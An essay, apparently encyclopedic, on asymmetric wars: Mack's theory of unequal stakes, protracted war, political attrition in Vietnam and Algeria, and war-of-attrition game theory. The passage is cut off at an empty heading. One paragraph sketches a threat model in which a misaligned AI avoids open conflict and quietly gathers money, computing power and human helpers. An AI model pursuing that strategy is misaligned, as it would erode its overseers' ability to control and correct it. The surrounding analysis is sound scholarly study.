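# Unequal stakes in long wars: distant powers, defenders fighting for survival, and misaligned AI

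## What are unequal stakes, and why would a weak side want a long war?

An asymmetric conflict is a war between sides whose material power is very unequal, such as an industrial state and a guerrilla movement. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the stronger side usually won these wars quickly. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about fifteen thousand men. After the Vietnamese took up guerrilla war in 1946, a French expeditionary force of nearly two hundred thousand could not hold Indochina, and an American force of half a million later failed in Vietnam too. These figures come from *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), in which the political scientist Andrew Mack argued that the small side wins such wars by using up the big side's limited political will.

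That argument depends on a difference in stakes. The Vietnamese were fighting over who would rule the country they lived in, while the French and the Americans could lose and go home. When one side has much more at stake than the other, the difference is called interest asymmetry. It gives the weak side a reason to want a long war, since the side with less to lose will probably tire first. It is less clear whether this reasoning applies when the stronger side has nowhere to withdraw to.

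### Power, stakes and resolve

Material power means soldiers, weapons, money, industry and population. It is the easiest part of a war to count, and scholars usually define asymmetry by it. Arreguin-Toft (2001) reports that the political scientist T. V. Paul set his threshold at a power ratio of one to two. But a state may not use all the power it has. By Mack's count, American troops in Vietnam made up about a quarter of one per cent of the American population at the peak of the ground war in 1968. The United States could have sent many more, but political limits kept the number down.

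Stakes are what a side stands to lose. They range from a little prestige to survival stakes, where a state, a regime or a people believes that defeat would end it. Governments in long wars tend to announce that vital interests are in danger. Mack thought the beliefs and political influence of the war's opponents at home mattered in the end, not whether the announcement was true. Stakes can also differ within one side. The European settlers in Algeria stood to lose their whole position if France withdrew, while most people in mainland France did not.

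Resolve is the willingness to keep bearing the costs of a conflict, and cost tolerance is the total cost a side will bear before it gives up. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz thought that resolve followed from stakes. He wrote in *On War* that the value of a political goal determines how much a side will sacrifice for it and for how long. Once the sacrifices exceed that value, the side has to give up the goal and make peace.

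This is roughly right, but people with a great deal at stake do not always fight. In Europe under Nazi occupation, Mack notes, most people saw surrender as more workable than resistance, at least until the war turned against Germany. Communists often led the resistance, because for them surrender meant extermination. So high stakes produce high resolve when people think fighting might work, or when surrender looks as bad as defeat.

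Another reason to keep stakes and resolve apart is that an observer can try to judge stakes before the war is over. The two are easy to confuse. Arreguin-Toft records that the political scientist Robert Pape placed Mack's explanation in a family of "balance of interest" arguments, which come very close to "balance of resolve" arguments. But inferring resolve from the result, by reasoning that the winner must have cared more, produces an explanation that fits every war and so can't predict the outcome of any.

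### Limited and total war

Clausewitz began with war in the abstract, a contest that continues until one side has disarmed the other. Military Strategy Magazine's *The Continuing Relevance of Clausewitz* translates his term for this as "pure war" and treats it as an ideal absent from the real world, although Clausewitz occasionally wrote as if Napoleon had achieved it. Clausewitz reasoned that if real wars followed this pattern, a war between two states of very unequal strength would be absurd, because the weaker would have no reason to start. Such wars happen because most wars stop well short of disarmament, when one side decides that success has become too unlikely or not worth the losses. He saw countless gradations between "a death struggle for political existence" and a war that a reluctant ally joins out of duty.

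Later writers called the two ends of this scale total and limited war, but they have never agreed on what "total" means. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Total War* (2016), Clausewitz used "total war" and "absolute war" interchangeably, and people have since used "total war" so broadly that the historian Brian Bond calls it a myth. An article in Military Strategy Magazine avoids the problem by dropping the term and classifying wars by their aim, following Clausewitz and the naval theorist Julian Corbett. An unlimited war aims to overthrow the enemy government, and a limited war aims at something less.

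Mack instead classifies wars by what each side stands to lose. A war is total for a side that faces invasion and occupation, or more broadly for any side that believes defeat would end it, and that side puts the war ahead of every other purpose. A war is limited for a side that can lose and survive, so the war has to compete with everything else that people want from their government. The two tests can give opposite results for the same war. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to overthrow its government, so the war was unlimited by Corbett's test, but it was limited by Mack's because nobody expected the United States to cease to exist if it failed.

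Mack's test is the more useful of the two for studying long wars because it bears on how long each side will keep fighting. It also allows a war to be total for one side and limited for the other, which is the situation he wanted to explain. He overstated slightly in calling the war "necessarily" limited for an external power, meaning a strong state that fights outside its own territory and can leave and survive. He conceded in passing that a popular holy war might lead such a state to mobilise fully, but set this possibility aside as irrelevant to his cases.

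### Why the weak side plays for time

A weak army fares worst in a decisive battle. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than ten thousand of the Sudanese who charged it and lost about fifty men. Material power matters most in such a battle, and the defenders' attachment to their country cannot make up for a lack of it. Mack's first condition for avoiding defeat is therefore that the weak side refuse to fight on the enemy's terms.

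Clausewitz argued that a weak side that cannot disarm its enemy can instead increase the effort and losses the enemy needs to succeed. The most important way to do this is "wearing out", the gradual exhaustion of the enemy's strength and will by the length of the struggle. Large aims take more strength than small ones, so a side that wants to outlast its opponent should choose the smallest aim available, which is to resist without trying to conquer anything. Each act of resistance achieves less than a successful attack would, but it is more likely to succeed, and the effects add up over time. Eventually the stronger side loses more than its object is worth and stops. The defender cannot be purely passive, though, because it has to destroy enough of the enemy's strength to make the object no longer worth pursuing.

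His example was Frederick the Great of Prussia, who was never strong enough in the Seven Years' War (1756–1763) to overthrow Austria and did not try. Frederick conserved his army until the allied powers found that the war was using up far more of their strength than they had expected, and they made peace. The example somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Frederick was also lucky. Russia left the coalition in 1762 because its empress died and her successor admired him.

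Mao Zedong (1938) set out the fullest plan for such a war in *On Protracted War*, lectures he gave ten months into Japan's invasion of China. The lectures gave their name to protracted war, the strategy of avoiding a decisive battle and prolonging the war until the stronger side weakens or leaves. Mao was arguing against Chinese who thought their country doomed and against those who expected to win quickly. Japan, he said, had the better army, industry and organisation, but it was comparatively small and short of men and materials, and its war would make it more enemies than friends. China was weak but vast, and could grow stronger. He forecast three stages. First, Japan would attack and China would defend. Then Japan would run short of troops and try to hold what it had taken, while guerrillas wore down its garrisons from behind. Finally, China would counter-attack and drive the Japanese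 back across the Yalu River.

Mao therefore held that Chinese forces should fight decisively wherever they were sure of winning, avoid battle wherever they were not, and never fight an engagement on which the fate of the whole nation depended. That meant giving up cities and provinces to gain time, as Russia had done against Napoleon. He compared risking the nation in one battle to a gambler betting all his money on a single throw, who cannot play again if he loses.

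Mao thought this method would not work in a small country, which has no territory to give up in exchange for time. He also argued that weakness alone does not make a war long, since big countries often annex small ones. He expected the war with Japan to be long because each side had real advantages, and because Japan's would shrink while China's grew.

Mao also differed from Clausewitz about how the war would end. He counted on Japanese soldiers growing weary of the war, but he called it an illusion to hope that moderates in Tokyo would stop it. He expected Japan's rulers to keep fighting until their downfall. His plan therefore required the weak side to grow strong, with foreign help, and then win. In Clausewitz's version, the enemy may stay strong to the end but decide that its goal is no longer worth the effort.

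The Chinese war is poor evidence that a weak side can complete Mao's third stage on its own. Japan surrendered in 1945 after losing to the United States in the Pacific, when it still occupied much of China and had launched one of its largest offensives there only a year earlier. Mao had listed international support among his conditions, so the outcome does not refute him.

The weak side has to survive until the war ends, whichever ending it hopes for. Mack says that insurgents (the weaker armed side, which tries to outlast the government it fights or to replace it) must keep some degree of invulnerability. In a classic guerrilla war a friendly population hides them, in an urban one they rely on the anonymity of the city, and in thinly inhabited country they may rely on mountains and forests. Henry Kissinger wrote in 1969 that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose," which is true when his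 opponent will eventually stop fighting.

### Four situations

Two facts about the stronger side help to predict whether it will stop fighting. One is whether it is fighting abroad or at home, which largely decides whether it can leave. The other is whether it believes its survival is at stake, which affects how much loss it will accept to keep fighting. A side fighting at home usually believes its survival is at stake and a side fighting abroad usually doesn't, but there are exceptions, and the table gives one war for each combination.

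| | **The stronger side does not believe its survival is at stake** | **The stronger side believes its survival is at stake** |
|---|---|---|
| **Abroad** | *United States in Vietnam, 1965–1973.* American troops went home without a military defeat, and South Vietnam fell two years later. | *Soviet Union in Hungary, 1956.* Soviet troops crushed the uprising within days, and Moscow kept control of Hungary for three more decades. |
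| **At home** | *France in Algeria, 1954–1962.* Paris governed Algeria as French territory, broke the rebels' network in Algiers, and granted independence all the same. | *White-ruled Rhodesia, 1965–1979.* The settler government broke with Britain, fought African nationalist guerrillas for years, and finally conceded majority rule. |

Some of these placements are debatable. Hungary bordered the Soviet Union but was not threatening to invade it. Mack rates the Soviet stake as very high because, he argues, Moscow feared that demands for self-determination would spread to the other satellites and eventually to the Soviet Union itself. That is a belief about survival, but the threat was less direct than the one an invaded people faces. Hungary is also weak evidence about endurance, because the resistance never managed to prolong the war. Algeria was legally part of France and was home to the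 settlers, but the voters who decided its future lived across the Mediterranean.

Mack, writing while the war in Rhodesia was still going on, did not class it as an asymmetric conflict, because he reserved that term for wars with unequal stakes and both sides there were fighting for their future. It does count under the more common definition, which is based on material power. Mack expected the settlers to be in many ways a harder enemy than a far more powerful distant state, since almost nothing would restrain their use of force. The settlers held out for years but eventually lost. By contrast, in Sri Lanka in 2006–2009 and in Russia's second war in Chechnya, the stronger side also fought on its own territory for what it saw as the survival of the state, and won. Survival stakes may make a government fight longer, but they do not guarantee victory.

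The theory is mostly about the left-hand column. The historian Larisa Deriglazova explains the success of weak powers by "the dilution of (the great power's) political will", as quoted in the Strategic Studies Quarterly review *Great Powers, Small Wars*. If that is how prolonging a war works, then against a stronger side whose will does not run out, each extra year might hurt the weak side more than it helps and give the stronger side time to learn. The weak side might still win by Mao's route, if it can use the years to change the balance of power.

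People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It might begin with few resources. It would have no territory or army and would run on computers that other people own and can switch off, so it would probably do badly in an open contest at that point. Like other weak sides, it would have reason to avoid a decisive fight and try to win slowly, collecting money, computing power and human helpers while people disagreed about whether there was a conflict at all. It is disputed whether humans would then behave like a distant power that loses interest or like a government that thinks it is fighting for its life. The AI also might not need to exhaust anyone's will, if delay alone let it grow strong enough to win.

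## How does a weak side exhaust a distant power?

Specialists in guerrilla warfare had spent years explaining how insurgents avoid defeat, and Mack mostly took that for granted. He wanted to know why a much stronger state would give up while its army was still intact. His answer starts from the fact that the weak side in the wars he studied could not invade the stronger state. The Algerian rebels could not land an army in France, and the Vietnamese communists could not land one in California. They therefore could not defeat the stronger state in the ordinary military sense. Even when the weak side destroyed a whole force in the field, the government at home was physically able to raise and send another.

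So something political must have stopped that government. Political attrition is Mack's term for a government's gradual loss of the political ability to continue a war. He noticed that insurgents could win this way from a military stalemate, or even after a military defeat.

The stronger states never came close to running out of men. Mack's figure for Vietnam, under a quarter of one per cent of the population, is slightly low, but the correction does not affect his point. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Peak U.S. Troop Levels* puts the peak at about 543,400 in April 1969, roughly 0.27 per cent of a little over 200 million people. According to *The War in Numbers* (2024), many other Americans took part from ships, or from bases in Thailand, Okinawa and Guam. The whole American military numbered about three and a half million in 1968, under 2 per cent of the population, compared with nearly 9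 per cent in 1945. France eventually sent four hundred thousand men to Algeria from a population of about forty-five million. That was more than three times the American share in Vietnam, as one might expect given that France counted Algeria as French soil, but still far below the share it mobilised in the world wars.

### How casualties turn into quarrels

In a limited war, ministries, interest groups and voters constantly propose things like buying fewer guns to build more houses. Nobody could seriously propose that in Britain, Mack's example of a total war, when it faced invasion in 1940. Its parties formed a coalition government and put off general elections until the war in Europe was over.

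Such disputes have little time to grow in a short war, which is why most colonial conquests met little opposition at home. Mack mentions two exceptions, the Boer War and the Irish rebellion of 1916–1922, which were both long and bitter and stirred up opposition in Britain. But Britain won the Boer War, so opposition at home does not always lead to withdrawal.

Mack called dead soldiers and destroyed equipment direct costs. He thought they mattered strategically only when they produced indirect costs, which are psychological and political. A small guerrilla army cannot kill enough soldiers to disable an industrial state, but each death, tax rise and conscription notice affects someone at home who may ask what it is for. People regard these burdens as necessary when their country is in danger, but otherwise the groups that bear them see no clear reason why they should.

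Stakes also affect how much cruelty people will accept from their own side. Mack compared the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which he said provoked no moral outrage in Britain, with the bombing, napalm and defoliants used in Vietnam, which provoked years of protest. He thought the reactions differed because people who believe their survival is at issue ask fewer questions about the means, not because the British were more callous. The comparison is broadly sound, but Mack overstated it. He believed that more people died in one night at Dresden than at Hiroshima, but a commission of historians concluded in 2010 that at most 25,000 people died at Dresden, far fewer than at Hiroshima. A few British people also protested against the bombing of German cities, including Bishop George Bell, who condemned it in the House of Lords in 1944.

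Soldiers may also wonder why they should risk their lives. Mack listed mutinies, desertion, drug addiction and the murder of officers in the last years in Vietnam, and wrote that some senior officers wanted to withdraw before morale collapsed completely. He thought this could not be explained without reference to the type of war. That is probably too strong, because much of the decline came after mid-1969, when American troops had begun to go home and those who remained knew their government no longer planned to win on the battlefield. Low morale was therefore partly a result of withdrawal as well as a reason for it.

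Mack argued that leaders end these wars because politics at home leaves them no choice, not because they come to see that they were wrong. He also rejected the idea of a general "war weariness" that spreads evenly through a population. Some groups support the war to the end, out of conviction or because they profit from it, while others turn against it as its burdens reach them. Their quarrel becomes a further burden because it takes up time the government needs for everything else. Eventually the balance of political forces shifts against the war, and the leaders concede. Mack drew the awkward conclusion that governments were "objectively correct" to accuse protesters of helping the enemy. He meant this as a description of the protests' effect, which he thought anti-war movements had underestimated.

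### What the insurgents have to do

The insurgents must therefore avoid defeat, and people in the enemy's country must be able to see that they have. Mack twice quoted Kissinger's remark, from *The Vietnam Negotiations* (1969), that the guerrilla wins if he does not lose. Kissinger's next sentence was "The conventional army loses if it does not win." Kissinger was a Harvard professor when he wrote the article, and he became President Nixon's national security adviser the month it appeared.

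He reasoned that an American victory was worthless unless it allowed American troops to leave, and that they could leave successfully only if the government in Saigon could survive without them. The North Vietnamese and the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, only had to preserve enough forces to dominate the population once the Americans tired of the war.

In Vietnam, the American command tried to kill enemy soldiers until Hanoi's losses became "unacceptable". Kissinger saw that Hanoi's side started most of the fights, so it could regulate its own losses to some extent. He also thought Americans fighting thousands of miles from home would accept far fewer deaths than Hanoi would on Vietnamese soil.

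The American figures for enemy dead were also unreliable. According to *The War in Numbers*, a low body count could damage an officer's chances of promotion, and many officers exaggerated or invented theirs. But many communist soldiers died of shelling, wounds or disease where no American could count them, probably enough to offset the inflated counts. The strategy therefore killed enormous numbers of people, but it failed because Hanoi kept fighting.

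Kissinger's maxim covers only half of Mack's argument. Insurgents who survive but do the enemy no harm can go on for decades without forcing it to leave. Mack argued that to win, they have to steadily increase the burden on the enemy, and that their best method is to provoke the stronger side into sending more troops. According to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of April 28*, the number of American personnel in Vietnam rose from 23,000 in early 1965 to 184,000 at the end of that year and 486,000 in 1967. Each increase cost more money and put more families at risk of losing someone.

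### Scattering or concentrating

The stronger side keeps sending reinforcements because of what guerrilla strategists called a "contradiction" in its position. Vo Nguyen Giap, who led the communist forces against France, explained it in *The strategy of General Giap* (1968), a set of extracts from one of his earlier books. The French had to scatter their troops to occupy Vietnam, and scattered units were easy to destroy. If they concentrated their troops, they could fight well but had too few men left to hold the territory. Giving up the territory meant abandoning the purpose of the war, which was to reconquer it.

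Suppose an occupier has ten thousand soldiers and a thousand villages to hold. If it puts ten soldiers in each village, they cannot resist a hundred guerrillas who gather for one night. Putting a hundred in each would take an army ten times as large, and keeping all ten thousand together would leave almost every village to the guerrillas.

Kissinger described something close to this in Vietnam. Over 90 per cent of the population lived on the coastal plain and in the Mekong Delta, but 80 per cent of American forces ended up in areas with less than 4 per cent of the population, looking for regular North Vietnamese units. In many villages, government officials ruled by day and left at night. The government had to succeed in probably well over 90 per cent of cases to persuade villagers that it could protect them. The Viet Cong had an easier job because they only had to show that they could punish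 people who worked with Saigon, and one assassination could shake confidence for months. Kissinger thought the United States would have negotiated from a better position with full control of 60 per cent of the country than with 60 per cent control of all of it.

Mack also argued that the government's attempts to ease its difficulties on the ground would worsen those at home, and vice versa. A large reinforcement would help the troops already there but raise the domestic costs of the war. Bringing some troops home to calm the opposition would leave the others more exposed.

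A distant power can recruit local soldiers, whose deaths cause less trouble in its capital. The United States did this on a very large scale in South Vietnam. *The War in Numbers* puts South Vietnamese deaths from hostile action at about 171,000 between 1965 and 1972, far more than the Americans lost. This did not save the American position, although it may have made the war last longer.

### Dien Bien Phu, Algiers and Tet

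In the spring of 1954 Giap's forces surrounded a French camp at Dien Bien Phu, in the mountains of north-western Vietnam. Giap says he had attacked weakly held places elsewhere to make the French disperse, and chose the camp because it was isolated and could be supplied only by air. It fell in May, and France agreed that summer to leave the north of the country. Mack pointed out that only 3 per cent of the French forces in Indochina took part, and that the United States was already paying most of the costs of the war. France could have continued, but the defeat left its government politically unable to send more troops.

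The figure of 3 per cent understates the loss. The garrison had about fifteen thousand men, between 7 and 8 per cent of the expeditionary force of nearly two hundred thousand that Mack mentions elsewhere. He presumably reached 3 per cent by also counting the locally raised armies. The garrison also included many of the best French paratroopers and Foreign Legion units. Still, France could have replaced these troops.

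The Battle of Algiers is a clearer case, because the strong side won the battle. In 1957 General Jacques Massu's paratroopers destroyed the capital's network of the National Liberation Front (FLN), the main Algerian rebel movement. The FLN never regained the military initiative, but Algeria became independent in 1962. Mack thought the victory had helped to cause the withdrawal. Massu's men tortured suspects on a large scale, and news of the torture mobilised opposition in France. Earlier in the war, French repression had also turned more ordinary Algerians against France than the militants had managed to on their own. In 1954 the interior minister, François Mitterrand, had said that "the only negotiation is war." Seven and a half years later President Charles de Gaulle granted everything the rebels had first asked for, and most French voters supported him.

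Mack did not think that sympathy for Algerians drove this change. Most French people cared no more for the FLN than most Americans did for the Viet Cong, and he thought the war's toll on the French themselves mattered most. Merom (2003), in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, gives moral objections a larger part. He argues that democracies fail against insurgents because they cannot balance the toll people will accept for practical reasons with the toll they will accept morally. French opponents of the war probably had both practical and moral objections. Merom's chapter on France describes several ideological camps that opposed the war, or only some aspects of it, each for its own reasons.

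The Tet offensive of 1968 is the most famous example, and the most disputed. In November 1967 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, told Congress that the United States was winning. At the end of January the Viet Cong and the North Vietnamese attacked cities all over South Vietnam. Kissinger judged Tet an American victory in strictly military terms, since the Viet Cong suffered very high losses and held only one of the provincial capitals they entered, Hue, for more than a few days. It was also a political defeat for the United States, because the attackers had shown that no place in the country was secure. President Lyndon Johnson refused a request for about two hundred thousand more troops, and on 31 March he announced that he would not run again.

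Tet was a less complete military defeat for the communists than this account implies. At the start of the offensive, the American command estimated that there were 55,744 North Vietnamese regulars in the South. By July, according to *The War in Numbers*, it had raised its estimate for January to 93,501. Partly because of these uncounted troops, the communists kept up very heavy fighting until late June despite their losses.

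Tet's effect on American opinion is easy to exaggerate too. In polls cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, 46 per cent of Americans said the war was not a mistake in December 1967, and 40 per cent still said so in April 1968. Late that year, fewer than 20 per cent wanted to withdraw. According to the Council, American troops fought for another five years, and two-thirds of American deaths in Vietnam came after Tet began. The offensive had more influence on politicians and officials. Teaching American History's *The Tet Offensive, January 1968* describes how Johnson narrowly beat an anti-war challenger in the New Hampshire primary in March, while his new defense secretary, Clark Clifford, opposed the troop request because he saw no end to the war.

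This fits Mack's idea that the balance of political forces matters more than general weariness. But political attrition worked slowly here, limiting the American effort in 1968 and ending it only in 1973.

Kissinger explained the delay by arguing that, whether or not Vietnam had been important in 1961, sending half a million soldiers had made it important, because other countries would now judge American promises by the result. Mack did not take this reason very seriously, and replied, in effect, that such claims matter only if the war's opponents believe them. But if a government believes them, escalation increases its stake in the war as well as its costs, so insurgents gain less from provoking escalation than Mack supposed.

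### What can slow the process

Mack observed that, as of early 1974, the external powers that had lost these wars were democracies. The Soviet Union had crushed resistance in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and Portugal, a dictatorship, had not yet lost its African wars. Some writers concluded that only open societies have this weakness. The French officer Roger Trinquier argued that France would have to change its whole social structure to keep defeatists at home from betraying the army in the field. Mack agreed that openness matters. The United States kept journalists out of the battle zones in Laos, and its bombing there caused far less controversy than its bombing of Vietnam. But he argued that closed societies can have this weakness too, because people in every political system compete over resources, though in a closed system they do so mainly inside the ruling elite.

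The Soviet victories in eastern Europe cannot settle the question, because any of three things could explain them. The Soviet Union was a closed society, it had a great deal at stake there, and it won before a long war could develop. Its war in Afghanistan was a better test. Soviet troops left in 1989 after more than nine years, although by then Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to loosen political controls at home.

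Settlers also slow withdrawal. They resist any move towards independence and may turn against their own government if it makes one, as many settlers in Algeria did. Mack notes that the French army's last job in Algeria was to hunt down the OAS, a terrorist organisation of settlers who refused to accept the peace.

Other interests can matter even when nobody's survival is in question. Mack attributed Portugal's stubbornness partly to its poverty. When Britain and France left their African colonies, their companies kept their investments and trade, so they lost little. Portugal's economy was too weak to compete without political control, and leaving would also mean losing future income from Angola's oil and minerals. Czechoslovakia mattered to the Soviet Union because it offered a direct route from western Europe to the Soviet border.

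Outside pressure can also decide whether a distant power withdraws. When the Dutch fought Indonesian nationalists in the late 1940s, the United States threatened to cut off Marshall Plan aid unless they settled. Britain faced little outside pressure in Kenya in the 1950s. Mack thought no general theory could predict such pressure, since it depended on the period and the alliances involved. But he called the American threat the critical factor in Indonesia, which contradicts his conclusion that internal dissent had caused every forced withdrawal.

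### Wars that the argument does not cover

Mack did not extend his argument to wars in which the stronger side is fighting for its own survival, a limit that readers of the article often miss. He imagined that if Lisbon abandoned Portugal's settlers, they might declare independence and fight on alone, as the white Rhodesians had. Even if the guerrillas were the same people with the same weapons, the war would become "a zero-sum struggle for ascendancy, essentially a civil war", in which the settlers were fighting for survival. He put Israel, Rhodesia and South Africa in this class. Such regimes might argue about how to fight the insurgents, but not about whether to. Mack expected almost no restraint on their use of force, so he thought the task of their opponents extremely hard.

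He classed the two world wars in the same way, along with any civil war that each side saw as a struggle for survival.

Much of his argument changes when the stronger side lives in the country. That side can lose militarily, because insurgents who grow strong enough can overthrow it, so the war takes priority over other spending. People accept conscription and taxes as necessary for survival, and they ask fewer questions about torture or bombing. Soldiers can see why they are fighting. The insurgents can still kill soldiers and destroy property, but these losses are much less likely to weaken political support for the war.

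Mack accepted the sociologist Lewis Coser's view that an outside threat unites a country only if its people already think it worth preserving and believe the threat is to all of them. By Coser's account, the French government could not overcome the country's divisions in the Second World War. So a government fighting for survival may still lose because its people do not support it. Rhodesia and South Africa both eventually conceded majority rule, for reasons that need a separate explanation.

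It can also be hard to say whether a side is fighting for survival. France had no survival stake in Algeria, but about a million settlers had something like one, and they could bring down governments in Paris. Mack admitted that "interest" was vague and hard to measure, and that there were too few asymmetric wars for a statistical test. He described his article as a framework for deciding which questions to ask. Other scholars have still tested his argument on large sets of wars, and Arreguin-Toft objected that the strategies each side chose explained the outcomes better than unequal interests did.

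### Two forecasts from 1974

Although Mack offered only a framework, he predicted that if insurgents kept imposing costs, the balance in the external power would "inevitably" shift towards the anti-war side, and he applied this to two wars that were still going on.

Portugal had been fighting independence movements in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau since the early 1960s. Mack had finished his main text when army officers overthrew the dictatorship in April 1974. He added a conclusion saying that the question was now when and how Portugal would withdraw. Portugal recognised the independence of Guinea-Bissau in September 1974, and it left Mozambique in June 1975 and Angola that November.

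The coup is good evidence for his claim that a dictatorship can also lose the political ability to fight. He had emphasised opposition from technocrats who wanted closer ties with the European Community, but the coup was mostly the work of middle-ranking officers who had served repeated tours in Africa and no longer believed they could win. Their motives are closer to what he said about morale in Vietnam.

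Mack's expectation about the settlers proved less accurate. He had thought their survival was at stake, but many of them were able to live elsewhere. According to a late note in his article, the threat of a settler declaration of independence arose briefly in Mozambique, then disappeared because so many whites left for Portugal and South Africa. Most of Algeria's Europeans had similarly moved to France in 1962.

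Northern Ireland went differently. Britain sent in troops in 1969 to contain violence between Protestants, who mostly wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and Catholics, many of whom wanted a united Ireland. The troops were soon fighting the Irish Republican Army (IRA). In 1974 Mack judged that the government had run out of initiatives, the IRA was undefeated and several campaigns in England to bring the troops home were growing. He was certain that these campaigns would gather strength, and he treated British withdrawal, like Portugal's, as a question of when and how.

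Britain stayed in Northern Ireland under the 1998 agreement, which kept the region in the United Kingdom for as long as a majority of its people wanted that. The IRA ended its armed campaign in 2005, and the British army ended its operation there in 2007, after thirty-eight years.

Britain most likely stayed in Northern Ireland because its losses stopped rising after 1972, the worst year. From the mid-1970s the government gave more of the work to the police and a locally recruited regiment, so fewer soldiers from Britain died. Paramilitary attacks killed roughly seven hundred members of the British armed forces during the conflict, about as many as the Americans lost in two average weeks of 1968. Polls in Britain often found more people for leaving than against, but few of them cared enough to threaten any government's hold on power. A government can keep fighting a limited war without putting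 it ahead of other goals if the losses are low enough.

Britain also had a reason to fear leaving, because its ministers expected a civil war next door. Protestants were a majority in Northern Ireland, and most of their families had lived there for centuries, so unlike the Portuguese settlers, they had no other home to return to. Mack expected them to set up their own state if Britain withdrew, and thought they would probably succeed. The war was limited for Britain, but many of the people it would have left behind believed their survival was at stake.

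## When does time favour the side with more at stake?

Mack's argument rests on a claim about who gives up first, a question game theorists study using a model called the war of attrition. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced it in the 1970s to explain animal disputes in which each contestant waits for the other to leave, and economists later applied it to strikes, lobbying and price wars. In the simplest version of the model, the side with more at stake tends to quit first, contrary to Mack's argument.

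### The paradox

Two sides are fighting over a prize that only one can have. Each bears a fixed cost *c* for every year that both keep fighting, and neither recovers it. The first to quit gets nothing, and the other takes the prize, which is worth *V* to it. Suppose for now that each side knows the other's *V* and *c*.

An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Levin's lecture notes *Wars of Attrition* (2004) describe several equilibria of the model. Side 1 may leave at once because it expects side 2 to stay for ever, or the other way round. Both sides may also fight, with each quitting at a random moment.

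To find how fast they quit in that last case, look at side 2 as it decides whether to wait a little longer. Waiting for a short time *dt* costs it *c*₂*dt*. If side 1 quits at rate *q*₁, there is a chance *q*₁*dt* that side 1 leaves in that time and side 2 wins *V*₂. If the expected gain were larger than the cost, side 2 would never quit, and if it were smaller, side 2 would quit immediately. Side 2 is willing to leave the moment to chance only if the two are equal:

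*q*₁*V*₂ = *c*₂, so *q*₁ = *c*₂/*V*₂, and by the same reasoning *q*₂ = *c*₁/*V*₁.

Each side's quitting rate therefore depends on the other side's stake. Suppose each side loses 1 a year by fighting, and the prize is worth 10 to side 1 and 50 to side 2. Side 1 then quits at a rate of 1/50 (2 per cent) a year, and side 2 at a rate of 1/10 (10 per cent) a year. Side 2 has five times as much at stake, but it quits five times as fast and wins only one war in six. The war lasts a little over eight years on average. Each side's average loss equals the prize's value to it times its chance of winning, so neither expects to gain by fighting.

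The arithmetic is right, but it is hard to believe that people behave this way. Side 2 wants the prize so much that a small yearly chance of victory is enough to keep it fighting, so it will consider leaving only if side 1 is very unlikely to quit in any given year. Nothing in side 1's situation gives it a reason to be that stubborn. *Continuing Wars of Attrition* (McAfee, 2000), an economics paper that applies the model to Vietnam and Algeria and cites Mack, calls the result a defect. The result is also fragile. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, found that the random-quitting equilibrium disappears when the yearly costs fluctuate unpredictably and the two sides get different payoffs from leaving.

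### What doubt does to the result

Small mistakes are enough to remove the paradox. If animals of one species follow a convention in which the owner of a territory stays and the intruder leaves, they never fight, so natural selection doesn't act on how long an owner would hold out. If animals sometimes mistake their role, a few fights take place, and selection does act on how long each side persists. Parker and Rubenstein (1981), in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, showed that the only convention to survive this selection is the one in which the animal with the lower ratio of *V* to *c* retreats. Hammerstein and Parker (1981), in *The asymmetric war of attrition*, analysed the same sort of contest, in which it is known which side has more to gain. This is close to the result Mack needs, except that the cost of fighting matters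 as much as the stake. A side with five times the stake but six times the yearly cost should leave.

In most wars each side is unsure what the other can bear. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, modelled two firms that each know their own costs but not the rival's. A rival with high costs would probably have left early, so the longer it stays, the lower its costs are likely to be. Each firm therefore grows more pessimistic over time. Similarly, each year that insurgents keep fighting gives a government more reason to think they can bear a great deal.

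But uncertainty alone does not determine who wins. *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) proved that a model with hidden stakes still has infinitely many equilibria. Even when two groups have the same range of stakes, one may be aggressive and the other passive just because everyone expects it. Nalebuff and Riley suggested adding a small chance that an animal becomes enraged and fights to the death, which leaves a single equilibrium.

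Levin's notes contain a version of this idea that applies to the example above. If each side has a 1 per cent chance of being the kind that never quits, side 1, with only 10 at stake, gives up at the start with a probability of about 97.5 per cent. To offset side 2's larger stake, side 1 would need roughly a 40 per cent chance of being that kind. A distant power's reputation for stubbornness can therefore make up for a small stake, but the reputation has to be very strong.

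Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) proved in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* that, when each side's stakes are hidden from the other, adding fighters who never quit yields a single equilibrium only if there is an upper limit to how much a side might value the prize. Such a limit is easy to name for a border province or a trade concession, but much harder to name when people think defeat would mean the end of their nation.

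McAfee's more basic objection was that if the weaker side nearly always concedes at the start, the theory explains why there is no war. In the few wars that break out in the example, side 2 still quits five times as fast as side 1. Mack was trying to explain wars that lasted for years and were won by the side with more at stake, a combination this version rules out.

The model can produce such wars if the two sides look alike beforehand and each knows only its own stake. Each side then has a limit on how long it will fight, which rises with its stake, and the war lasts until the side with the lower limit reaches it. A modest difference in stakes can produce a large difference in these limits. In the symmetric equilibrium with stakes spread evenly between 0 and 1, a side with a stake of 0.9 is prepared to fight about seven times as long as a side with a stake of 0.5, partly because it expects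 to outlast most opponents.

Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, found that when the two sides do not look alike, the side believed to be weaker leaves almost at once, even if its real stake is higher. A later version, *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025), adds that greater uncertainty about a side tends to make it stronger. Insurgents therefore get the full benefit of their larger stake only if the enemy knows about it or at least cannot rule it out. That gives them a reason to accept visible losses early in a war, and it gives governments a reason to announce, truthfully or not, that vital interests are in danger.

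### When means run out

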